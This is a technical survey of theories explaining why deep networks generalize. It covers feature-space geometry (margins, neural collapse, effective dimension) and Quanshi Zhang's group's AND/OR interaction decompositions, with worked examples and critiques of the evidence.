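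Margins give a direct reason to expect generalization, because the network will correctly classify new pictures of cats if their features differ from those of the training cats by less than the margin. A sufficient margin also keeps classes separable, with high probability, after random projection to far fewer dimensions, according to a theorem cited in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025). Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov projected the features of three trained networks at random and fitted a new linear classifier to each result. Going from 2,048 dimensions to 128 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from 82.4% to 80.2%. Going from 768 dimensions to 64 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for a vision transformer and 0.1 points for the language model BERT. Evidently these networks make little use of most of their feature dimensions when they classify.

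Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the extreme case. They kept training classifiers after the training error had reached zero, and the last layer's features settled into a very regular arrangement. It has four properties:

1. The features of each class shrink toward their average, the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the average of all classes.
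3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with its mean.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The second property is that the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1). The angle is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three, and about 96 degrees for ten. No arrangement of K vectors of equal length can place every pair further apart. For ten classes with means of length 1, any two means are 1.49 apart and the boundary runs halfway between them, so every training example has a margin of about 0.75.

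Real networks only approach this state. To measure the first property, Chou and colleagues divide the variance within classes by the variance between them in each direction, add up the ratios, and divide the total by the number of classes. For example, if two classes have a variance of 4 between them and 1 within them along the line that joins them, the measure is 0.125. If the variance within them falls to 0.04, the measure falls to 0.005. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the properties begin to appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually.

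Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved during the late phase of training in which neural collapse occurs, which made collapse an appealing explanation for generalization. But collapse is defined in terms of training examples, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports settings in which greater collapse accompanied worse test performance.

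### Evidence on familiar kinds of data

Ansuini and colleagues gave early evidence that geometry predicts accuracy. They took 14 networks trained on ImageNet and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each network's last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152, one of the most accurate networks, to about 25 for AlexNet, the least accurate. They correlated at 0.94 with test error, measured as the share of images whose true class was missing from the network's top five guesses. The estimate also passed the shuffled-label test, since it stayed high in the last hidden layer of a network trained on permuted labels.

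Schulte and Rügamer's proof changes what this number means but doesn't remove the correlation. The choice of networks is a more serious weakness. The correlation was 0.99 within the ResNet family, but those five networks differ mainly in depth, so almost anything that changes steadily with depth would have predicted their accuracy about as well.

Separability also behaves roughly as the geometric view predicts. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports that, after a few epochs, the hidden layers usually separate the classes better than the raw data do, and that layers closer to the output separate them best, which agrees with Alain and Bengio's probe results. This separability seems to come from training on the labels, because an older method that trains each layer in advance without labels made the classes less separable than in the raw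 data, even though the layers had learned useful features.

Dyballa and colleagues measured separability in six pretrained networks after further training on 15 classes from CIFAR-100. They gave a clustering algorithm the features and the number of classes, but no labels, and scored how well its groups matched the true classes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In each network's best layer, the scores for the 15 trained classes were between 0.71 and 0.84. Scores tended to rise with accuracy during training, but the ranking of networks by score didn't match their ranking by accuracy. The Swin transformer had the lowest score of the six, yet its accuracy was 95% and only one other network was more accurate. Compactness helps but isn't necessary, because flat boundaries can separate classes that don't form round clusters.

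The scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.26 for five kinds of flowers that the networks had not been trained on, and the best layer was often in the middle of the network. The last layers may well separate the training classes best because they have discarded information irrelevant to those classes. Chou and colleagues likewise found that networks with strongly compressed class clouds tend to do worse on new classes.

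### Yadav's comparison of 52 networks

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the participation ratio on a much larger set of networks. The set had 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 million to 306 million weights and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. For each network, Yadav passed 2,000 images through every layer and computed the ratio from the pooled features, without labels. The output dimension is the ratio at the last layer before the classification. To get the total compression, Yadav divided the output dimension by the first layer's dimension and took the natural logarithm. A network that goes from 100 to 10 therefore has a compression of −2.3, and more negative values mean stronger compression.

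Larger networks tend to be more accurate, which could produce a correlation by itself, so Yadav also computed partial correlations. These compare only the parts of each quantity that the number of weights doesn't predict.

| Correlation with accuracy | ImageNet images | ImageNet images, size held constant | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 images, size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
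| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Highest dimension in any layer | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Yadav's headline figures of 0.75 and −0.72 come from the last column, where the images were of a different kind from those used in training. For ImageNet the figures are 0.67 and −0.71, so each quantity accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy that size leaves unexplained. The number of layers predicts accuracy nearly as well. Networks from the same family also resemble one another, so these 52 networks provide less evidence than 52 independent ones would.

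Accurate networks had both a higher output dimension and stronger compression, so they must have tended to spread the data over more directions at the start. For example, a network that goes from 400 dimensions to 40 has a compression of −2.3, which is stronger than the −1.6 of a network that goes from 100 to 20, and it still ends with more dimensions.

Yadav also trained 11 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The output dimension rose with accuracy, from 1.9 for a small MobileNet at 84.0% to 4.2 for DenseNet121 at 95.3%. It predicted the networks' final accuracy after 20 of the 50 epochs, before their current accuracy did.

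In language tasks, the correlation had the opposite sign. Yadav fine-tuned eight BERT-type models on SST-2 to classify sentences as positive or negative, and output dimension correlated with accuracy at −0.96. The smallest model had a dimension of 4.43 and an accuracy of 83.5%, while the best had a dimension of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3%. The correlation was −0.94 across four models on MNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, using three categories.

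Good networks may be approaching the number of directions that their task requires, from whichever side they start, which would explain both signs. Fully collapsed features have a pooled dimension of K − 1, which is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. The best language models had fallen close to those values, with dimensions of 1.27 and 1.89, while the CIFAR-10 networks were still well below 9 and rising. This would also explain why Ansuini and colleagues found that lower is better, if their estimate mostly reflects the shrinking of each class and Yadav's mostly reflects the spread between classes. Varying the number of classes while keeping the network the same would be a good test.

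Dong and colleagues found a similar threshold in regression, where a network predicts several numbers instead of a class. They trained networks to control simulated robots and compared the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's features with that of the targets. When the features had fewer dimensions than the targets, performance was poor and improved with more dimensions. Features that lie along a single line, for example, can't encode two joint movements that vary independently. Above the threshold, networks whose features had fewer dimensions performed better when data were scarce or noisy.

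For 15 larger language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between total compression and output dimension. This provides little evidence about generalization because it doesn't involve accuracy. Compression is also calculated from the output dimension, so some correlation between them follows from the definition.

### Adding noise and removing directions

Yadav argues that geometry causes accuracy, based on two interventions on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first added random noise to the features just before the classification step. As the noise increased, the effective dimension rose and accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94 across three networks. On ResNet18, all four types of noise tested gave correlations stronger than −0.9.

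| Network | Accuracy before | Dimension before | Rise in dimension, strongest noise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | 9.8 | 219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | 9.2 | 217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | 10.0 | 666 | −75.7 points |

However, noise simultaneously widens every class cloud, reduces margins and makes some pictures cross a boundary. It would do all this whether or not effective dimension had any influence of its own.

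In the two ResNets, dimension itself seems to have had little effect, since it rose more than twentyfold and accuracy hardly changed. To see how this can happen, suppose that features vary in nine of 512 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 9 to about 228. But a flat boundary is affected only by noise in the one direction perpendicular to it, where the noise is still small compared with the distance between classes. The type of noise also mattered. Randomly switching off features (dropout) and adding uniform noise each raised ResNet18's dimension by about 42, but dropout lowered accuracy by 0.86 points and uniform noise by 0.43.

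DenseNet121 is the outlier. Yadav attributes its collapse to its many connections between layers, which spread small disturbances. However, the noise entered at the penultimate layer, after those connections, so DenseNet's features may just be small compared with the noise.

In the second intervention, Yadav used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the features vary most. Keeping nine of 512 directions left ResNet18 within 0.15 points of its original accuracy. Going from nine directions to eight lowered its accuracy by about three points, ResNet34's by 2.1 and DenseNet121's by 3.2. Nine is also the number of dimensions that ten equally spaced class means span.

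So lowering ResNet18's dimension by 2.4 did more harm than raising it by 219. Accuracy depended on whether the directions that separate the classes survived. This fits the geometric view in general, but it is evidence against effective dimension as the cause. Yadav describes the PCA result as an improvement in geometry, yet accuracy at best stayed within a few hundredths of a point of where it was. Both interventions also altered trained networks at test time, and the same noise would presumably hurt accuracy on training images too. The interventions therefore show what a trained classifier depends on, but not why its accuracy carries over to new images.

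### Theories that derive error from geometry

Two theories from 2026 use geometry to derive how error should behave. Li and Xu took a similar approach with their pointwise bound, which shrinks when the features entering each layer use few directions.

*Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) begins with diffusion models, which generate images or shapes by removing noise step by step. It defines the representation gap as the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest point the model can produce. A diffusion model that fits its training objective perfectly can produce only its training examples. If n examples cover a surface of d dimensions, the spacing between neighbors is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the gap shrinks as n^(−2/d).

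The amount of data needed to shrink the gap grows quickly with d, the dimension in the exponent. Halving the gap takes twice as much data when d is 2, but 1,024 times as much when d is 20. Built-in symmetries lower d. If a model treats all rotations of a shape around an axis alike, each example supplies all its rotated copies, and the model needs data only along the remaining dimensions. For points on a sphere, this lowers d from 2 to 1, so ten times as much data reduces the gap a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Perera and colleagues confirmed both rates in simulations and extended the result to supervised prediction.

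This account explains why natural images, which vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, can be learned at all. It explains less about trained networks, because d depends only on the data and the symmetries of the architecture. Two networks with the same architecture and data therefore have the same predicted rate, no matter how differently training has arranged their features.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, do use what training has learned. Their features are gradient features, which list how much the output for one example would change with each weight. (The similarity K_t in Guo and colleagues' formula compares two inputs by these same lists.) In the simplest case, where the output depends linearly on the weights, their effective dimension is

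Σ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²,

where μⱼ is the strength of the gradient features along their j-th main axis and λ is the size of the penalty on large weights. As in Wilson's count of directions, strong axes add nearly 1 and weak ones nearly 0. For strengths of 4, 4, 1 and 1 with λ = 1, the sum is 1.78. A real network requires a correction for the curvature of its loss.

The proof relies on stability: a model generalizes if replacing one training label hardly changes its predictions. Kharel and colleagues show that the average squared change is at most 4σ² · d_eff / n, where σ² is the variance of Gaussian noise in the labels, d_eff is the expected effective dimension and n is the number of training examples. With σ² = 1, d_eff = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.04. Under further conditions, the generalization gap is of the order of √(d_eff / n), or 0.1 in this example, up to a constant factor. They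 also prove that the effective dimension is small if the gradient features fall into a few tight groups and the curvature is well behaved. This comes close to proving the geometric view's central claim, that compact clusters lead to good generalization. The bound also agreed with the gaps observed in experiments.

The theorem applies to networks trained with squared loss and assumes that the trained network's predictions vary smoothly under small changes to the labels. It covers unseen data only in a narrow sense, because the inputs stay fixed and only their noisy labels are redrawn. Extending the guarantee to new inputs requires further assumptions about how they relate to the training inputs.

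## Rewriting a network's decisions as interactions between parts of the input

The geometry of feature space shows how far a picture lies from a decision boundary, but not which parts of the picture put it there. A network that relies on grass to recognize cows could still have compact, well-separated clouds of features. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which includes Cheng and colleagues, therefore looks for the reasons behind each decision, as we do when we judge a person. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* that people can tell reliable reasoning from unreliable by talking to one another. But engineers mostly train language models to produce the right outputs, and have no well-developed method for comparing the patterns behind those outputs.

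The group rewrites a network's score as a sum of interactions, each of which is the effect of a particular set of words or image patches. In *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bird classifier in which red features and a long beak together raise the score for "flamingo". They argue that if the score is the sum of such effects, the network will generalize as well as the effects do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, also object to treating generalization as a single property of the whole network. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (2025) goes further and discusses whether these effects could explain deep networks from first principles, though it acknowledges that the problem is open.

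All of this depends on the rewriting, which has to be accurate and also short enough to be useful.

### Masked inputs and the score

Researchers choose n parts of an input, for example ten words of a sentence. They then hide some of the parts, run the network and record its score. Each part is either visible or hidden, so the input has 2ⁿ versions, or 1,024 for ten parts.

Masking a part means replacing it with a baseline value that is supposed to carry no information. Cheng and colleagues use the average color of all the images for an image patch and a special mask token for a word. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) masks images inside the network, by overwriting a block of activations in an early layer with a fixed vector. For three-dimensional shapes, it moves the points of the masked part to the center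 of the shape. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice of the best baseline an open problem. It starts from average values and adjusts them slightly to make the explanation as short as possible. The length of an explanation therefore depends on both the network and the baseline.

The score v is usually the log-odds of the correct answer,

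v = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class or, in a language model, to a particular next token. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 10% gives −2.2. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so an effect of 0.41 raises the odds by about half. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, report an effect of this size for a physics prompt. It raised a language model's score for the word "acceleration" when "laws", "of" and "motion" were all visible.

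### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction is an effect that is present only when every part in a set is visible. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates it with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only when they appear together, so masking any one of them removes the effect.

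An OR interaction takes effect when at least one part in the set is visible. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative, and the effect disappears only if both are masked. Lou and colleagues describe AND interactions as synergy and OR interactions as redundancy. Effects can be negative, as in one of their prompts, where an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the score for the next word, "rules", by 0.53.

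The order of an interaction is the number of parts in its set. The interaction "take it easy" has order 3, and the OR interaction between "boring" and "disappointing" has order 2.

If the explanation uses only AND interactions, the effect of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two sets, and v(T) is the score when only the parts in T are visible. For two parts, the formula becomes v(both) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none), which is what the pair adds beyond the contributions of its members. For three parts, it gives what all three add beyond the contributions of the single parts and the pairs.

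The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who work together should divide what they earn. Harsanyi (1963) introduced the quantity, now called the Harsanyi dividend, in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. The dividend of a group of players is the part of its earnings that no smaller group within it accounts for. Zhang's team replaces the players with words or patches and the earnings with the network's score.

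The effect of an OR interaction has a similar formula,

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T),

where N is the set of all n parts and N∖T is what remains visible after masking those in T. For a single part, this is the drop in the score when that part alone is masked. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, note that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of visible and masked exchanged.

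### An example with two words

Suppose an input has two words, a and b. The network's score is 0 when both are masked, 1 when only a is visible, 0.5 when only b is visible, and 4 when both are visible. These scores correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 62% and 98%.

With only AND interactions, the effect of a is 1, the effect of b is 0.5, and the effect of the pair is 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. With only OR interactions, the effect of a is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, the effect of b is 4 − 1 = 3, and the effect of the pair is −(4 − 0.5 − 1 + 0) = −2.5.

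| Visible words | Score | Sum of AND effects | Sum of OR effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 3.5 − 2.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 − 2.5 |
| a and b | 4 | 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 | 3.5 + 3 − 2.5 |

Both readings reproduce every score exactly, but they describe the network differently. In the AND reading, the two words contribute little on their own and much more together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this idea with "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. In the OR reading, each word contributes a lot by itself, but a penalty of 2.5 applies if at least one of them appears.

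The group chooses between such readings with a sparsity rule that favors the smallest sum of absolute effects. This sum is 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4 for the AND reading and 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 = 9 for the OR reading, so the rule favors the AND reading.

More familiar explanation methods give each word a single number. The best known uses the Shapley value, also from game theory, which divides each AND effect equally among its members. Here the value would be 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 for a and 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 for b. These add up to 4, but a reader can no longer tell from them that most of the score depends on having both words.

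### The universal matching theorem

The agreement in the table is an instance of a general result, which the group calls the universal matching property. For any network, any input and any choice of visible parts T,

v(T) = v(none) + Σ I_and(S) + Σ I_or(S),

where the first sum covers the AND interactions whose parts are all in T and the second covers the OR interactions with at least one part in T. The equation holds for all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input.

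With AND interactions alone, the proof solves for the effects in order, from single parts up to the full set. The effect of each single part is whatever it adds to v(none), the effect of each pair is whatever it adds beyond v(none) and the effects of its two parts, and so on. Each step has exactly one solution. Ren, Li and colleagues proved the theorem for this case, and Li and Zhang proved that the OR formula is also the only one that works with OR interactions alone.

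When AND and OR interactions are combined, the description is no longer unique. Chen and colleagues split each score into two portions, v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T), and apply the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. The total matches the network for any choice of γ. There are now about twice as many effects as scores, so infinitely many descriptions fit perfectly.

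The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights or a table of 1,024 arbitrary numbers, so an exact match is no evidence that the network reasons with these patterns. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) raises the possibility that the effects are "just a mathematical game". The claim about networks is that a few effects are enough, whereas an arbitrary table would need about as many effects as it has entries.

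### The sparsest description

To find a short description, the researchers adjust γ to minimize the sum of all absolute effects. This is the LASSO method from statistics, which tends to push many effects to zero. They call an interaction salient if it exceeds a chosen threshold and treat the rest as noise.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up three AND conditions and the condition "x₄ or x₅". Describing it takes four effects with both AND and OR interactions, but six with AND interactions alone, because "x₄ or x₅" has to be rewritten as x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ and x₅). The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs in the OR condition. If a network recognizes the sky whenever any of ten patches is blue, one OR effect describes this rule, while AND effects alone would take 1,023.

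Allowing a small error also shortens the description. Each effect is a sum of many scores, so their random noise accumulates. An AND effect of order 6 combines 64 scores, and if each contains independent noise, the noise in the effect is eight times that in a single score. Li and Zhang therefore allow an error of up to 5% of the difference between the scores of the fully visible and fully masked inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou allow 2% of the average difference.

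The sparsity rule doesn't always give a single answer. In the two-word example, no description can have a total below 4, because when both words are visible, every effect is active and the effects must add up to 4. The AND reading reaches this minimum, but so does a description that gives 0.5 to a, nothing to b, 3 to the AND of the two words and 0.5 to their OR. This second description also reproduces all four scores.

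Something similar happens in real networks. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from the language model BERT, using the same sentence from a collection of movie reviews but different starting values for γ. They kept the 100 strongest interactions each time, and only 21% were the same. To address this, they searched for interactions that several networks share. Many different short lists of interactions are thus possible, and someone who wants to know the network's reasons needs more than sparsity to choose between them.

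### Conditions for sparsity

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for expecting few salient interactions. It derives a limit on their number from three conditions, using only AND interactions.

1. Interactions above a certain order have no effect.
2. The average score rises as more parts become visible. The average is over all ways of leaving a given number of parts visible, so a particular word may still lower the score.
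3. The average score doesn't fall too fast as parts are masked. If ū(m) is the average gain over the fully masked input with m parts visible, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for every smaller number m′.

For the third condition, the average p in each of three language models was between 1.11 and 1.18. When p = 1.18, the condition requires at least 44% of the average gain to remain after half of the visible parts are masked.

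Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of a given order is at most proportional to a power of n whose exponent is p plus a correction term. The number of possible interactions doubles with each added part, so for long inputs only a tiny fraction could be salient. But the limit also involves dividing by a factor that measures how much positive and negative effects cancel, and the proof works only if this factor isn't extremely small.

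Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each, which gives 1,024 possible AND interactions.

| Model | Sentences with a rising average | Salient interactions in those sentences | Salient interactions in the others | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

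The limit was several times higher than the actual counts. Sentences that violated the second condition had more salient interactions, as the theory would suggest, but still far fewer than 1,024. So the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails. One is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The answer depends on every digit, and no small group of digits helps predict it. Other cases are scores that follow a periodic function and high-order OR patterns such as the blue sky.

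Zhang, Ren and Lou reduced the conditions to two and allowed both kinds of interaction, so a high-order OR pattern is no longer an exception. They kept the requirement that the average score rises, which they call monotonicity. They replaced the other two conditions with smoothness, which requires that

| v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k) | ≤ C/n,

where v̄(k) is the average score with k parts visible and C is a constant. In words, the average gain from revealing one more part may differ only slightly from the gain from revealing the next. With n = 10 and C = 1, the two gains may differ by at most 0.1, on a scale where the full input scores no more than 1.

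In the two-word example, the average scores are 0, 0.75 and 4, so the quantity between the bars is 4 − 1.5 + 0 = 2.5, which is the AND effect of the pair. Smoothness therefore limits the size of the average AND effect across pairs of parts.

The new pair of conditions no longer excludes high-order interactions in advance. This is a small change in practice, because the earlier experiments allowed interactions among up to nine of the ten words and excluded only the interaction among all ten. Zhang, Ren and Lou report that their two conditions hold for most inputs in the networks they tested.

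### The cancellation factor

Their limit on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (ηε).

Here ε is both the threshold for a salient effect and the permitted error. To find M, one adds up the effects of each order, separately for AND and OR, and then adds the absolute values of these totals. M is the smallest result compatible with the average scores, within the error ε. The factor η is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of all the individual absolute effects. It is 1 if effects of the same kind and order never cancel, and 0 if they cancel completely. For example, if the only effects were AND effects of order 2 with values 1, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, their total would be 0.1, their absolute values would add up to 2.5, and η would be 0.04.

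The limit holds because each salient effect has a strength of at least ε. If the absolute totals come to M, the individual effects have a combined strength of M/η, so at most M/(ηε) of them can be salient.

Suppose M = 1 and ε = 0.02. The limit is 133 interactions when η = 0.376, 500 when η = 0.1, and 5,000 when η = 0.01. The last limit is useless for an input with ten parts because there are only about 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions.

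Monotonicity and smoothness can't guarantee a reasonable η, because they constrain only average scores. For example, there are 252 ways to leave five of ten parts visible, and a network's scores for these versions could vary randomly while their average stayed on a smooth, rising curve. Such a network would have many large interactions that almost cancel within each order. Ruling this out requires showing that η is not close to zero.

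Zhang, Ren and Lou measured η instead of deriving it. In language models it averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs. In image networks it averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 for over 86.9% of inputs. These values are high enough for the limit to be informative in most cases. But calculating η requires the strengths of all the interactions, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly. The formula explains why the count is low in networks whose interactions researchers have already extracted, but it can't yet predict a low count for a new network.

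M also comes from a numerical survey. For each setting of n, C and ε, Zhang, Ren and Lou drew 10,000 average-score curves that met both conditions and reported the value of M that 95% of the curves did not exceed. This value covers typical curves, but some permitted curves have a larger M.

### Counts and accuracy in 2026

The direct measurements are stronger evidence for sparsity than the proofs. Zhang, Ren and Lou extracted AND and OR interactions from four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 100 sentences, and a 3D-shape classifier on 100 motorbikes. They used ten parts for each picture and sentence and nine for each motorbike.

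The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input. This average stayed fairly stable as models grew, so sparsity doesn't seem to be limited to networks of a particular size.

They then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and used them to predict the network's score for every masked version. The predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.997, with a variation of 0.002 across models), so these 100 interactions captured nearly everything that masking did to the output. For a picture or sentence, 100 interactions reproduced 1,024 scores. Qin and colleagues, at Tongji University, similarly found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions nearly matched the outputs of language models, and 100 out of 2,048 is about 5%.

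Other papers from Zhang's group give different counts. Ren, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough, and Lou and colleagues give a typical range of 50 to 150. The counts differ partly because the papers used different thresholds. Ren, Gao and colleagues counted effects above 5% of the strongest one in the same input, whereas the 2026 threshold was 2% of the average difference between the scores of the visible and masked inputs.

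All these figures apply to a small selection of the input's parts. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided each picture's activations into 25 blocks, masked only the ten with the strongest average activation, and always left the other 15 visible. For sentences, they picked meaningful words and phrases by hand. If a network recognizes a cow by its head together with the grass, that interaction can appear only if blocks from both are among the ten. If the grass always stays visible, its influence is counted as part of the head's effect.

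So few parts are used because an exact calculation requires running the network on every masked version, about a million runs for 20 parts and 34 million for all 25 blocks. *Learning to Understand* (2024) shows how to use fewer runs to compute the Möbius transform, the general mathematical name for the AND formula. If at most K effects are nonzero and none involves more than t parts, the required number of runs grows only in proportion to K · t · log n. Because this method assumes sparsity, it is most useful when there are other reasons to expect sparsity.

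*SPEX* (2025) also finds sparsity, using different building blocks. It writes the scores of masked inputs as a sum of parity functions, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain parts is masked. It reports that the scores of deep networks need few of these terms, most of which involve few parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that language models need about 200 terms.

Low-order interactions are simple in both descriptions, because an AND of two parts takes only four parity terms, but high-order interactions can be simple in one and complicated in the other. An AND of ten parts takes 1,024 parity terms, while the odd-or-even task, which is complicated to describe with ANDs, takes just one. A network's logic may therefore look simple in one description and very complicated in another. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation,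 and describe their method as projecting whatever patterns the network uses onto the space of interactions.

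## What interactions show about generalization

About 100 interactions can reproduce a network's score for a picture, so researchers can test each interaction separately instead of judging the whole network. For example, an interaction between red features and a long beak will help a bird classifier with new flamingos, because most flamingos have both. An interaction between the red features and a particular clump of reeds will help only with the training picture that contains those reeds. Quanshi Zhang's group, which has done nearly all the work on this question, uses two measures to distinguish these two kinds of interaction.

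### Comparing effects on training and test data

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compare an interaction's average effect on the training examples of a class with its average effect on the test examples. They use only AND interactions, and combine all those of one order into a Jaccard similarity,

Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

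where aᵢ and bᵢ are the sizes of an average effect on the training and test data. Each interaction has one entry for a positive effect and another for a negative one, so an effect that changes sign lowers the similarity. For example, suppose a class has two interactions of order 2. One has an average effect of 0.8 on the training data and 0.6 on the test data, and the other has 0.4 and −0.2. The smaller values add up to 0.6 and the larger ones to 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4, which gives a similarity of 0.43. Identical averages would give 1.

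Zhou's team computed this for seven-layer networks trained on tables of census records and TV news data, and for AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Low-order interactions usually had more similar effects on the two sets than high-order ones. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with four image networks and four image datasets.

The score makes most sense when each part means the same thing in every example, as the "age" column of a census table does. Image patches are matched by position, and the top left patch may contain a beak in one photograph and sky in another, so a low similarity could mean only that the birds are in different places. Zhang, Ren and Lou avoided this problem by marking nine named parts, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 photographs of people wearing glasses. The 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the salient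 interactions in a typical face. For motorbikes, also marked with nine named parts, the figure was 68.7%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weakness of high-order interactions to noise. An AND interaction behaves roughly like a product with one factor for each part, so disturbances in the parts multiply. In the simplest case of their theorem, the interaction has an average effect of 1 and a variance of

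(1 + δ²/α²)^m − 1,

where m is the order, δ is the standard deviation of the noise in each part, and α is the distance between a part's normal value and its baseline value. If δ is half of α, the variance is 0.25 for one part, 2.05 for five and 8.3 for ten. In real networks the variance also grew roughly exponentially with the order. Adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input computed to mislead the network, reversed the sign of high-order effects more often than that of low-order ones.

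This sensitivity could also lower the similarity score for a statistical reason. If an effect varies a lot between pictures, its average over a limited number of them is inaccurate, so the training and test averages will differ even if the network treats both sets alike. Comparing two random halves of the training set would show how much of the decline comes from this sampling error.

Zhou's team found stronger evidence by making networks overfit. They gave wrong labels to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The more wrong labels a network had to fit, the stronger its high-order interactions usually were, and the more slowly it learned its low-order ones. The strength of high-order interactions therefore passes a mild version of the shuffled-label test, but it may still fail to rank networks that all trained on correct labels by how well they generalize.

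High-order interactions also seem harder to learn. In another experiment, a small network with ten on-off inputs had to output 1 only if every input in a certain set was on. It learned small sets directly, but for large sets it first learned a mixture of wrong low-order interactions and later replaced them.

### Agreement with a second network

Searching many test examples for the same interaction takes a lot of computing, especially with text. He and colleagues therefore train a second, baseline network on the test data and give both networks the same input. They count an interaction of the original network as generalizable if it is also salient in the baseline network, with the same sign. The average generalization power is the share of the original network's total interaction effect that comes from generalizable interactions.

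Both networks receive the same picture, so a patch has the same content for each. But a single baseline network may miss valid patterns. Using more baseline networks reveals more of these patterns, though He and colleagues consider it an open problem whether to count an interaction that appears in only one baseline network. The score also fails the prediction test, because computing it requires a network that has already learned the test data.

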